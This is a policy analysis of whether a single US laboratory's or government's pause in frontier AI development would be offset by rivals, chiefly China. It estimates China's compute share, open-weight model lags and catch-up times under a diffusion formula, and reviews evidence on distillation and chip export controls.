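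OpenAI did not obviously lose customers. By 23 August its annualised revenue had risen by 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to Willison. Most of that growth was due to GPT-5.6, which came out in July. A company can apparently delay its next model without losing much business while its current one is selling well, though it is unclear for how long.

OpenAI's pause did not immediately prompt others to follow. Anthropic had published a report days earlier arguing that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and it carried on. The heads of the main laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September, but OpenAI's example may not have been the reason. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a source who said the Hugging Face break-in had already changed thinking across the laboratories. The break-in could therefore explain both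 OpenAI's pause and the September statements.

### Would a pause by one laboratory achieve anything?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, also quotes him as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone".

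Kaplan's remark is too strong, because a lone pause reduces total research even among equally advanced laboratories. The paused laboratory could also spend its freed compute on safety research that the others could use. In June, Anthropic made the more careful claim that a lone pause would accomplish much less than a collective one. According to a Fudan University summary, Anthropic reasoned that it would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

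In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. Anthropic would therefore have a strong commercial reason to reject a lone pause even if the leakage rate were low, though this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

Supporters of a lone pause reply that all this assumes the other laboratories will simply take whatever they can get, when a pause might also change their minds. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have suggested in the past that they would stop if the others did. Restraint can also get a government's attention. When Anthropic held back an earlier version of Mythos because it was so good at hacking, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute.

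Sceptics answer that Mythos posed a specific danger that officials could easily understand. A pause over the general risk of losing control of AI would be harder to explain, and a company can probably do this only once. If it resumed development three months later with little to show for the pause, people would take its next warning less seriously. Some people who want AI development to slow therefore think a company should not pause alone until there is clearer evidence of danger.

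The disagreement is largely about how likely the other companies are to follow. In the example, a 12-month pause that nobody joins makes the milestone arrive 1.5 months earlier. If both rivals joined for the full 12 months, it would arrive 12 months later. Judged only by the expected date, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of their joining is above about 11%. If they would join for only three months and otherwise keep their old pace, the chance has to be above 33%. The 2026 episodes are not good enough evidence to tell whether the actual chance is above either threshold.

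A shorter, conditional pause would be more promising. In Qi's model of two competing developers, voluntary commitments to delay can hold if they are public and each side can detect cheating. A laboratory could stop for three months, let outsiders verify the pause, and resume if nobody joined. Few customers would leave in that time. If the rivals ran 3% faster, as in the middle row of the first table, a failed attempt would bring the milestone forward by about three days. A 3% chance of persuading both rivals to stop for the same three months would offset that, but not any loss of credibility from a failed attempt.

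## Using shares of world computing power to limit the estimate

If the US government slowed all of its own developers, most of the remaining leakage would come from abroad, chiefly from China. Nobody knows in advance how hard China would try to speed up, but its access to chips limits how much it could. It could move existing chips to AI research from other work, such as serving customers, and it could buy or rent more. Adding these together gives an upper limit on the acceleration.

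### How much of the world's compute China has

Published figures for China's share of world computing power range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI starts from manufacturers' sales and assigns the chips to buyers, so its estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

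ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all the chips Chinese developers can use add up to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Adding the components of this estimate one at a time, and dividing by Epoch AI's world total of 20 million, explains most of the gap.

| What the count includes | Running total, in H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally, plus Huawei's | 1.16 million | 6% |
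| Chips from smaller Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The last two rows, smuggled chips and rented capacity, are the least certain. For smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's 452,000, and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because public allegations cover nearly 300,000 and nobody knows what fraction of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Rented capacity is even harder to estimate because the big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's range for the whole count is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100 equivalents, or 9% to 24% of the world total.

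Counting chips by location gives a figure in between. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show roughly where they go. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. A Taiwanese news report on the same data puts the American share of new compute at 78% for the first half of 2026. It also puts China at about 18% by number of chips, which overstates its share of compute because many of those chips are weak, partly due to export controls.

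The 15% figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which collected public reports of about 500 large clusters and added up their performance by country as of March 2025. The figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so its closeness to ChinaTalk's 14% is a coincidence. Measuring performance in 16-bit arithmetic raises the figure. The Chinese clusters have about 21% of the American total by that measure, but only 13% in H100 equivalents, because chips that can't do faster 8-bit arithmetic score lower in that unit.

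Pilz and colleagues also estimate that their sample covers only 10–20% of the world's computing capacity, but under 4% of Google's own chips and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for China. The missing Google chips make the American total too low, and the missing Nvidia chips do the same for the Chinese total. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also use Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

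The ceiling should be based on the compute that Chinese developers can use, so 14% is a better starting point than 5%. If the US government cut off foreign rentals as part of a slowdown, the figure would fall to about 9%.

### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

Comparing the largest data centres makes China look much further behind. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months earlier.

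Horinger's estimated capacity was 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

This 14-fold gap between sites overstates the national gap. Horinger has only about 3% of the compute in ChinaTalk's count, and the United States leads by a factor of five to seven in the national totals. The site comparison matters more for training runs that have to happen in one place, but developers can spread some training over several sites and run many small experiments almost anywhere.

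### From chips to research speed

Research compute is a country's total compute multiplied by the share it gives to AI research. The research elasticity then converts a change in research compute into a change in speed:

New speed ÷ old speed = (new research compute ÷ old research compute)^elasticity

Suppose China has 2.8 million H100 equivalents and gives a quarter of them, or 0.7 million, to AI research. If it raises that share to a half, research compute doubles to 1.4 million. If the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is one half, research speed rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

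| Change in research compute | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles (share rises from 25% to 50%) | 23% faster | 41% faster | 74% faster |
| Triples (share rises to 50%, and total compute grows by half) | 39% faster | 73% faster | 141% faster |
| Quadruples (every chip goes to research) | 52% faster | 100% faster | 203% faster |

The elasticities and the starting share of a quarter are assumptions. The starting share matters a great deal, because a country that already uses half its compute for research can double that amount only by giving up all other uses. Even for the American cloud companies, Epoch AI finds it unclear whether customers, internal laboratories or the companies' own products use the most compute.

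The chips in other uses are also busy. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). To redirect them, Chinese companies would have to take chips away from customers, when China's six leading AI firms together already earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The government could make up the lost revenue, but the scenario in the last row of the table would still require shutting down every AI service in the country.

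China's total compute cancels out of this calculation, so doubling the research share gives the same 41% whether the country has 5% of the world's compute or 15%. China's share of world compute does affect effort leakage. If both countries start with the same research share, and the United States then stops completely while China doubles its own share, effort leakage in compute equals China's total compute divided by America's. With 72% of the world's compute in the United States, leakage is about 7% if China has 5% and about 20% if it has 14%.

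Frontier leakage can still be very high. If the follower in the earlier worked example, which starts six months behind, works 41% faster from the first day of the leader's 12-month pause, it arrives before the end of month 13 and frontier leakage is 94%. Frontier leakage is 78% with an elasticity of 0.3 and 114% with an elasticity of 0.8. It exceeds 100% in the second case because the follower arrives before the leader would have without the pause.

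These figures are too high if some of the follower's progress comes from copying, which extra research compute does not directly speed up. If copying supplies half of its progress and continues at the same pace, the follower arrives at about month 15 and leakage is still 76%. China's small share of world compute is therefore good evidence that it could not replace most of the lost American research, but weak evidence that it could not close a six-month gap.

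### What the ceiling leaves out

The formula assumes that research methods stay the same. A rival that finds a more efficient way to train models makes more progress with the same chips, and a shortage of compute gives it a strong reason to look for one. Nobody has a good way to separate the gains a slowdown caused from those that would have happened anyway.

H100 equivalents can also understate the usefulness of some chips because they measure arithmetic performance, while running a finished model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic performance but matches it on some of this work. ChinaTalk counts roughly 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100 equivalents. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. That would be too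 high for training in general, but reinforcement learning involves running the model many times, so the right figure for that stage could be well above 2.8 million. For Huawei's chips, H100 equivalents may instead be an overstatement, since the chips' real performance may fall short of their specifications.

A national total also doesn't show how many developers share the compute. Suppose the leading Chinese laboratory has a tenth of the country's research compute and the government merges all the laboratories into one project. The project would have ten times the leading laboratory's compute and, with an elasticity of one half, would progress about 3.2 times as fast. China's total wouldn't change, so effort leakage measured in compute would be zero, but the first arrival could come much sooner. A merger on that scale would be slow and disruptive, and the laboratories use different chips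 and software. Even so, the possibility of a merger is the most serious weakness of the ceiling, because a merger needs no new hardware.

Over several years, a rival can also build new data centers. At Horinger, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first AI building started operating 20 months later, in June 2025. If China started a similar campus in response to a 12-month American pause, it would probably open after the pause had ended, but one started at the beginning of a three-year pause could open early enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. DeepSeek plans a cluster of at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's Horinger projection implies that each chip is worth roughly half an H100, so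 the cluster would have at least roughly 80,000 H100 equivalents. Both projects were under way without a slowdown, so neither counts as a response to one.

China could add computing power faster by buying chips than by making them, if the United States allowed the sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as about one H100, so the sale would roughly double ChinaTalk's total for China. Assuming an elasticity of one half, China could then speed up its research by about 40% without taking any chips from customers. A government that slowed its own laboratories while approving such a sale would raise the limit on how much development could shift to China.

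According to the customs data, about 18% of compute is outside the United States and China, nearly twice the Chinese share. Projects that foreign governments support made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies own most of them. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips already includes some of this capacity. If Chinese developers rented another third of it and used the same proportion for research as they do with their other chips, their research would go about a fifth faster. A wealthy country could also invite American researchers to continue their work there, which an estimate limited to China would miss.

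Any upper limit based on shares of computing power must be tied to a date, because the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. China's holdings at the end of 2025 are weak evidence of how much computing power it could use in a pause that begins in 2027.

### Signs that the ceiling is too low

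The clearest sign would be a Chinese model whose training used more compute than its developer was thought to have. A single case might only mean that the developer had rented chips abroad or borrowed them from another company. Several cases at once would suggest that the national count was wrong.

Trade records can reveal missing chips earlier. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its smuggling estimate already allows for much undetected trade, so the ceiling would need to rise only if such gaps became much larger. Satellite images could also show that the count is too low, if analysts found many more working buildings with the dense cooling that AI chips need than the known chips could fill.

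Official Chinese figures have not yet contradicted the estimates. According to a government speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, slightly below the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If it is for 32-bit arithmetic, which is more demanding, the true capacity would be larger. Chinese announcements often omit which type of arithmetic they refer to.

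Even if the chip count is right, the conversion from compute to speed could be wrong. If a Chinese laboratory doubled its research compute and then progressed twice as fast, with no sign of extra copying, either an elasticity of one half would be too low or the laboratory's methods would have improved. In either case, the 41% could no longer be used as an upper limit.

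## Measuring how far rivals lag and how long they need to catch up

A 41% rise in research speed helps a rival three months behind more than one a year behind. Many groups have measured the lag, and their estimates range from about two to ten months. But a government considering a pause most needs to know how long the rival would take to catch up once the leader stopped, which can be much longer than the lag.

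### Matching scores to dates

Analysts usually measure a follower's lag by how long ago the leader first reached the follower's score on some test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the strongest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points on an index built to compare models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

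The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because 29 more days passed. If the next record-setting open-weight model comes three months after Kimi and is also 64 days behind, the lag will reach about 155 days just before that release. The average over the cycle would be about 110 days, so measuring on release day makes followers look closer than they usually are.

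Counting from the publication of the weights, by contrast, makes the lag look longer. Moonshot released the model in October, before publishing its weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The lag to that release was only one to two months. An estimate of leakage should use the release date, because a rival can use its own model before anyone else can download it.

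Companies release models weeks or months apart, so the leader has rarely had a model with exactly the follower's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the lag despite this. The first, which Raschka uses, compares the follower's model with the leader's next model above its score, which understates the lag. The second uses the leader's next model below that score, which overstates the lag. The third fits smooth trend lines to both sides' scores and compares those.

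Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity by comparing the best one with the models that scored just below and just above it. In October, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that this put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Those dates imply a lag of six to seven months, which is the result Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

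### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, depends heavily on the test used. The lowest estimate comes from a general index of AI capability, which yaroslavvb charts in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined tests from five domains, using a statistical method that estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short hacking tasks and some simulated attacks on whole networks.

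| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | More than 7 months |
| Tests in five domains (CAISI) | About 8 months |

Part of the spread comes from which skill is tested. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was released. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network attack. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. But automating AI research also requires long stretches of independent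 work, so the longer lags are probably the better guide for that milestone.

A developer can tune its model on questions that resemble a public test, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. It can't easily do this for a test whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The private tests may also cover harder skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

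Nearly all these comparisons use released models, while a pause in development would stop work on unreleased ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, and a Chinese company's are one month ahead, the true lag is two months longer than the lag between their public models. But Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping more of their best models private, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. If so, measurements of open-weight models will increasingly overstate how far behind China is.

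Some open-weight models are American. The best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi.

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, and its latest results suggest little change since. Epoch AI estimates that the lag on its general index has averaged four months since January 2026, after an earlier estimate of three. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

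The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. This is a judgment for which the group shows no calculation, but it covers much of the range from other sources. The general indices put the lead at roughly four months or less, and CAISI puts it at eight. Four to eight months is therefore reasonable for a policy estimate, though a three-month lead is also worth testing.

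### From the lead to the catch-up time

A follower's lag, meaning how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, can differ from the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of software task they can complete. Closed models handled tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones, and task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' pace, task length takes 4.4 months to grow by a factor of 1.74, which is the reported lag. At their own faster pace, open models would catch up in only 3.1 months if closed models stopped improving.

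But the 3.1-month figure is based on the follower keeping its present pace. If much of that pace comes from copying, the follower will slow down as it approaches a leader that has stopped, and Gan calculates by how much.

Let G be the gap in capability between leader and follower. Each month, the follower advances by a fixed amount, a, through its own research, and closes a share, d, of the gap by copying:

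Follower's speed = a + d × G

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. The copying part shrinks with it, while the follower's own research continues. To find when the gap reaches zero, add the constant a/d to it. The sum, G + a/d, shrinks each month by d times its own size, because d × (G + a/d) = a + d × G. It is therefore an ordinary exponential decay. The sum starts at G + a/d and has fallen to a/d when the follower draws level, so it has shrunk by a factor of 1 + dG/a. The time this takes is:

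Catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d, where u = dG ÷ a

Here G is the gap at the moment of the halt, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at that moment. Diffusion therefore supplies a share u/(1 + u) of the follower's total progress, which is 80% if u is 4.

Now suppose that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. The leader's speed was then also a + dG, so it had covered the gap in G/(a + dG) months, which is the raw lead. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression that depends only on u:

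Catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If the follower copies nothing, the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. The more the follower depends on copying, the higher the ratio.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. With a six-month lead, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. At that value, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, and the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's normal pace.

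The follower closes most of the gap early. Measured in months of the leader's normal progress, the gap falls from 6 to 3.5 after three months, to 1.9 after six and to 0.7 after nine. By the end, the follower has little left to copy and is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

The table below applies the same formula to other leads and catch-up times. Each cell gives the share of the follower's progress that would have to come from diffusion.

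| Raw lead | Catch-up in 9 months | Catch-up in 12 months | Catch-up in 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 85% | 94% | 97% |
| 6 months | 58% | 80% | 89% |
| 8 months | 21% | 58% | 76% |

The middle column uses the AI Futures Project's numbers and runs from 58% to 94%. The bottom row is more worrying for anyone who wants to quote a diffusion share, because the catch-up time is a guess, and a three-month error in it moves the share from 58% to 21% or 76%.

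Two rivals with the same measured lag can take quite different times to catch up with a paused leader. If the true lead is three months, as on Raschka's measure, and u is still 3.9, the follower catches up in six months. That assumes the follower's own research still runs at a fifth of the leader's pace and the lead is shorter because the follower copies faster. The lead might instead be shorter because the follower does more research itself. If copying still closes 13% of the gap each month, as with a six-month lead, the follower's own research must be running at 60% of the leader's pace, and it catches up in 3.8 months.

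The two rivals would also progress at different rates after catching up with the leader. If the leader paused for 12 months, both would catch up with at least six months of the pause left. In that time, the rival that mostly copies would advance by little more than one month's worth of the leader's normal progress, and the leader could soon retake the lead. The other rival would advance by about five months' worth.

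These estimates assume that the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. If the lag had been shrinking, the follower was moving faster than the leader, and the same lead and catch-up time would imply a larger share of diffusion. For example, if the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 within a year, roughly the change that AISI measured in cybersecurity, the follower covered 14.5 months' worth of progress in 12. At that pace, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time would imply a share of about 88% instead of 80%.

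### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that merely slows still gives its follower something to copy. If the leader advances at speed v, the gap grows by v each month and shrinks by a + dG. The two balance when

G = (v − a) ÷ d

If the leader's speed, v, is greater than the speed of the follower's own research, a, this resting gap is positive and the follower never overtakes. If v equals a, the gap shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so the leader still stays ahead. If v is less than a, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader reaches the final milestone first.

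With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the leader could cut its speed by up to 80% without ever losing first place. This limit equals the diffusion share because the rest of the follower's speed comes from its own research. Under the least favourable figures in the table, an eight-month lead and a nine-month catch-up time, the limit is 21%.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead but have less time for a later pause. If the leader in the six-month example halves its speed, the gap shrinks towards 2.2 months' worth of progress. A full stop would then give it about 6.8 months before the follower caught up, compared with 12 at the start. If it instead cuts its speed by 90%, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months.

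Gan also works out a more realistic version, in which compute keeps growing and AI speeds up research. Fitted to the same six and 12 months, it gives an initial diffusion share of 81%. A leader that normally puts half its compute into capability research could cut this to about 0.9% of its compute and stay ahead, but at 0.5% the follower would pass it after about 20 months. The leader can cut so far partly because research speed falls much less than compute does, and partly because the follower's own research in this version runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability.

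Because compute keeps growing, the follower would also close the same gap faster if it started later. If both countries stopped for a year and the follower then resumed alone, it would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. After a two-year stop, it would need 5.7 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months even if it started immediately, so catch-up time also depends on the effect of chip controls.

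### Evidence that rivals copy

Gan calculated the 80% diffusion share from the AI Futures Project's 12-month estimate, so it is only as reliable as that estimate. Gan labels the share as implied by the model, not directly measured. The AI Futures Project chose 12 months because it believes that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. Citing the 80% as evidence that China depends on copying would therefore be circular.

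There is direct evidence that Chinese laboratories distil American models. Anthropic says these laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and also use American models as tools in their research. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a way to avoid building their own data pipelines. Anthropic sells the models being copied and wants the government to stop the practice, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, which makes the Chinese sources more persuasive. Even if all these claims are accurate, they establish that distillation is common but not how many months it saves.

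Anthropic argues that closing off both distillation and access to American chips could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. In Gan's formula, with the six-month example and a leader at its normal pace, halving the rate of copying would double the resting gap to 12 months, and cutting it to a quarter would raise the gap to 24. The two estimates are compatible, but neither confirms the other, because Anthropic's figure also includes the effect of chips and the formula is based on a guess.

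Differences between skills might reveal more. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at its release, but it did poorly at hacking. On a test of 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Those models gained full control of the target system in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have seen few examples of that skill. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test measured abilities that ordinary users could not have copied.

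This fits the distillation theory, but it would also fit a company that cared more about programming than hacking or tuned its model to public tests. Open models already lag about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones, with no blocked requests to explain the difference. NIST, the US standards agency, also notes that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on that single test.

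Later models make the strong form of the theory less convincing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. If followers could acquire this skill only by questioning the model, the restriction should have held them back for a long time. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of AISI's new attack simulations within about four months of Mythos 5's release in June.

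Zhipu may still have copied something useful, because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Zhipu could have distilled from other models. GPT-5.5 also came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, with a similar cyber score. But the top of Gan's range, 94%, implies that a follower's own research runs at only 6% of the leader's pace. Such a follower would probably have struggled to develop what it could not copy so quickly, so 94% looks doubtful, while 58% or 80% remains plausible.

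There is much less evidence on the other kinds of copying. A published algorithm is available to everyone, including laboratories that would have found it themselves a month later, and nobody has calculated how much time such publications save. American laboratories also use techniques that Chinese ones pioneered. Gan's formula has no term for this, so it may understate how much the leader would lose if the follower slowed down or became more secretive.

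The formula treats copying as gradual, so it would not apply if a rival stole the leader's weights. That rival would catch up at once and could then continue with its own research. A 12-month catch-up time therefore assumes that no such theft succeeds during the pause, which is uncertain because security at AI companies is weak.

### How to measure diffusion directly

An American laboratory could estimate how much time distillation saves by training two of its own models with the same compute and methods, but giving only one of them a stronger model's answers. It would then convert the difference in their scores into months of progress at the frontier. The experiment would need to use the amounts and kinds of data that Chinese laboratories collect, and it would not measure the time rivals save through published algorithms or theft.

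American companies also have records of the accounts they have closed for distillation. They could compare how many answers a rival collected in each subject with how much its next model improved there. Strong gains in heavily copied subjects, and weak gains elsewhere, would support a high diffusion share. But the rival may have collected answers in the subjects it was working on anyway. To rule this out, the companies could block copying in some subjects, chosen at random, and see whether progress in those slowed.

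An interruption in access to leading models could also test how much rivals depend on copying them, if it lasted long enough. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, they were unavailable for 18 days. Even if Chinese laboratories got 80% of their progress from copying, and copied only those two models, they would have lost only about 14 days of progress. Existing tests can't detect a delay that short when new models arrive weeks or months apart.

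Analysts might be able to separate copying from own research using past data, without any intervention, because the formula predicts that a follower moves faster when it is further behind. Suppose a follower keeps pace with the leader when the gap is 6 months, but advances at only 80% of the leader's speed when the gap is 4.5 months. Each month of gap then adds about 13 percentage points to its speed, and extending the line to a gap of zero gives about 20% of the leader's speed, which is the part due to own research. Growth in the follower's compute could easily distort this calculation, and so could measurement error. If one test makes a follower look two months further behind than it is and the next test is accurate, the follower will seem to have made two months of extra progress just when the gap looked widest, and an analyst would mistake that progress for copying.

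A pause would provide evidence of how much a rival relies on copying the leader, but slowly. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States could pause and speed up again if China was about to take the lead. If the United States paused with a six-month lead, a rival that copied nothing would be three months behind after three months. A rival that got 80% of its progress from copying would be about 3.5 months behind, and current tests could not reliably tell the two apart. After six months, the difference would be almost two months and much easier to detect, but the rival that copied nothing would have caught up by then.

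## Reading the evidence from chip export controls

Since October 2022, the US government has tried to slow China's AI development by limiting the chips China can buy. This is the closest any policy has come to an experiment on how fast a rival can build up computing power after losing its best supplier. The experiment is messy because the rules changed almost every year, smugglers got around them, and in 2026 China turned away chips that the United States was willing to sell.

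### How the rules changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales to China of chips above a performance threshold. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) recounts that Nvidia designed versions that stayed within the limit and that BIS banned them a year later. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with one of these versions, the H800, according to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The first year of controls is therefore poor evidence of how Chinese developers cope with a real shortage.

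Pilz and colleagues note that the US government tightened its limits on chipmaking tools in December 2024. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In January 2026, the administration began to consider applications to export the much stronger H200, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

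The United States tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026 for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. A day later, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

### Where China's chips came from

Few H200s reached China legally. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China approved its first imports in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance of about 100,000 chips outside the mainland, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

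In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 3% of the 2.84 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers can use. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import. At the same price they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's sales, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or AsiaOne's figure is too high. If AsiaOne's figure is right, Beijing was leaving enough chips idle to raise China's computing power by about a fifth.

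Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Whatever the reason, part of China's shortage in late 2026 was its own choice, so blaming all of it on American controls would overstate their effect.

Smuggling made up for some of the missing legal sales. Over 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI. In one case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. But even the high estimates of smuggling fall well short of the millions of chips China would need to match the big American cloud companies.

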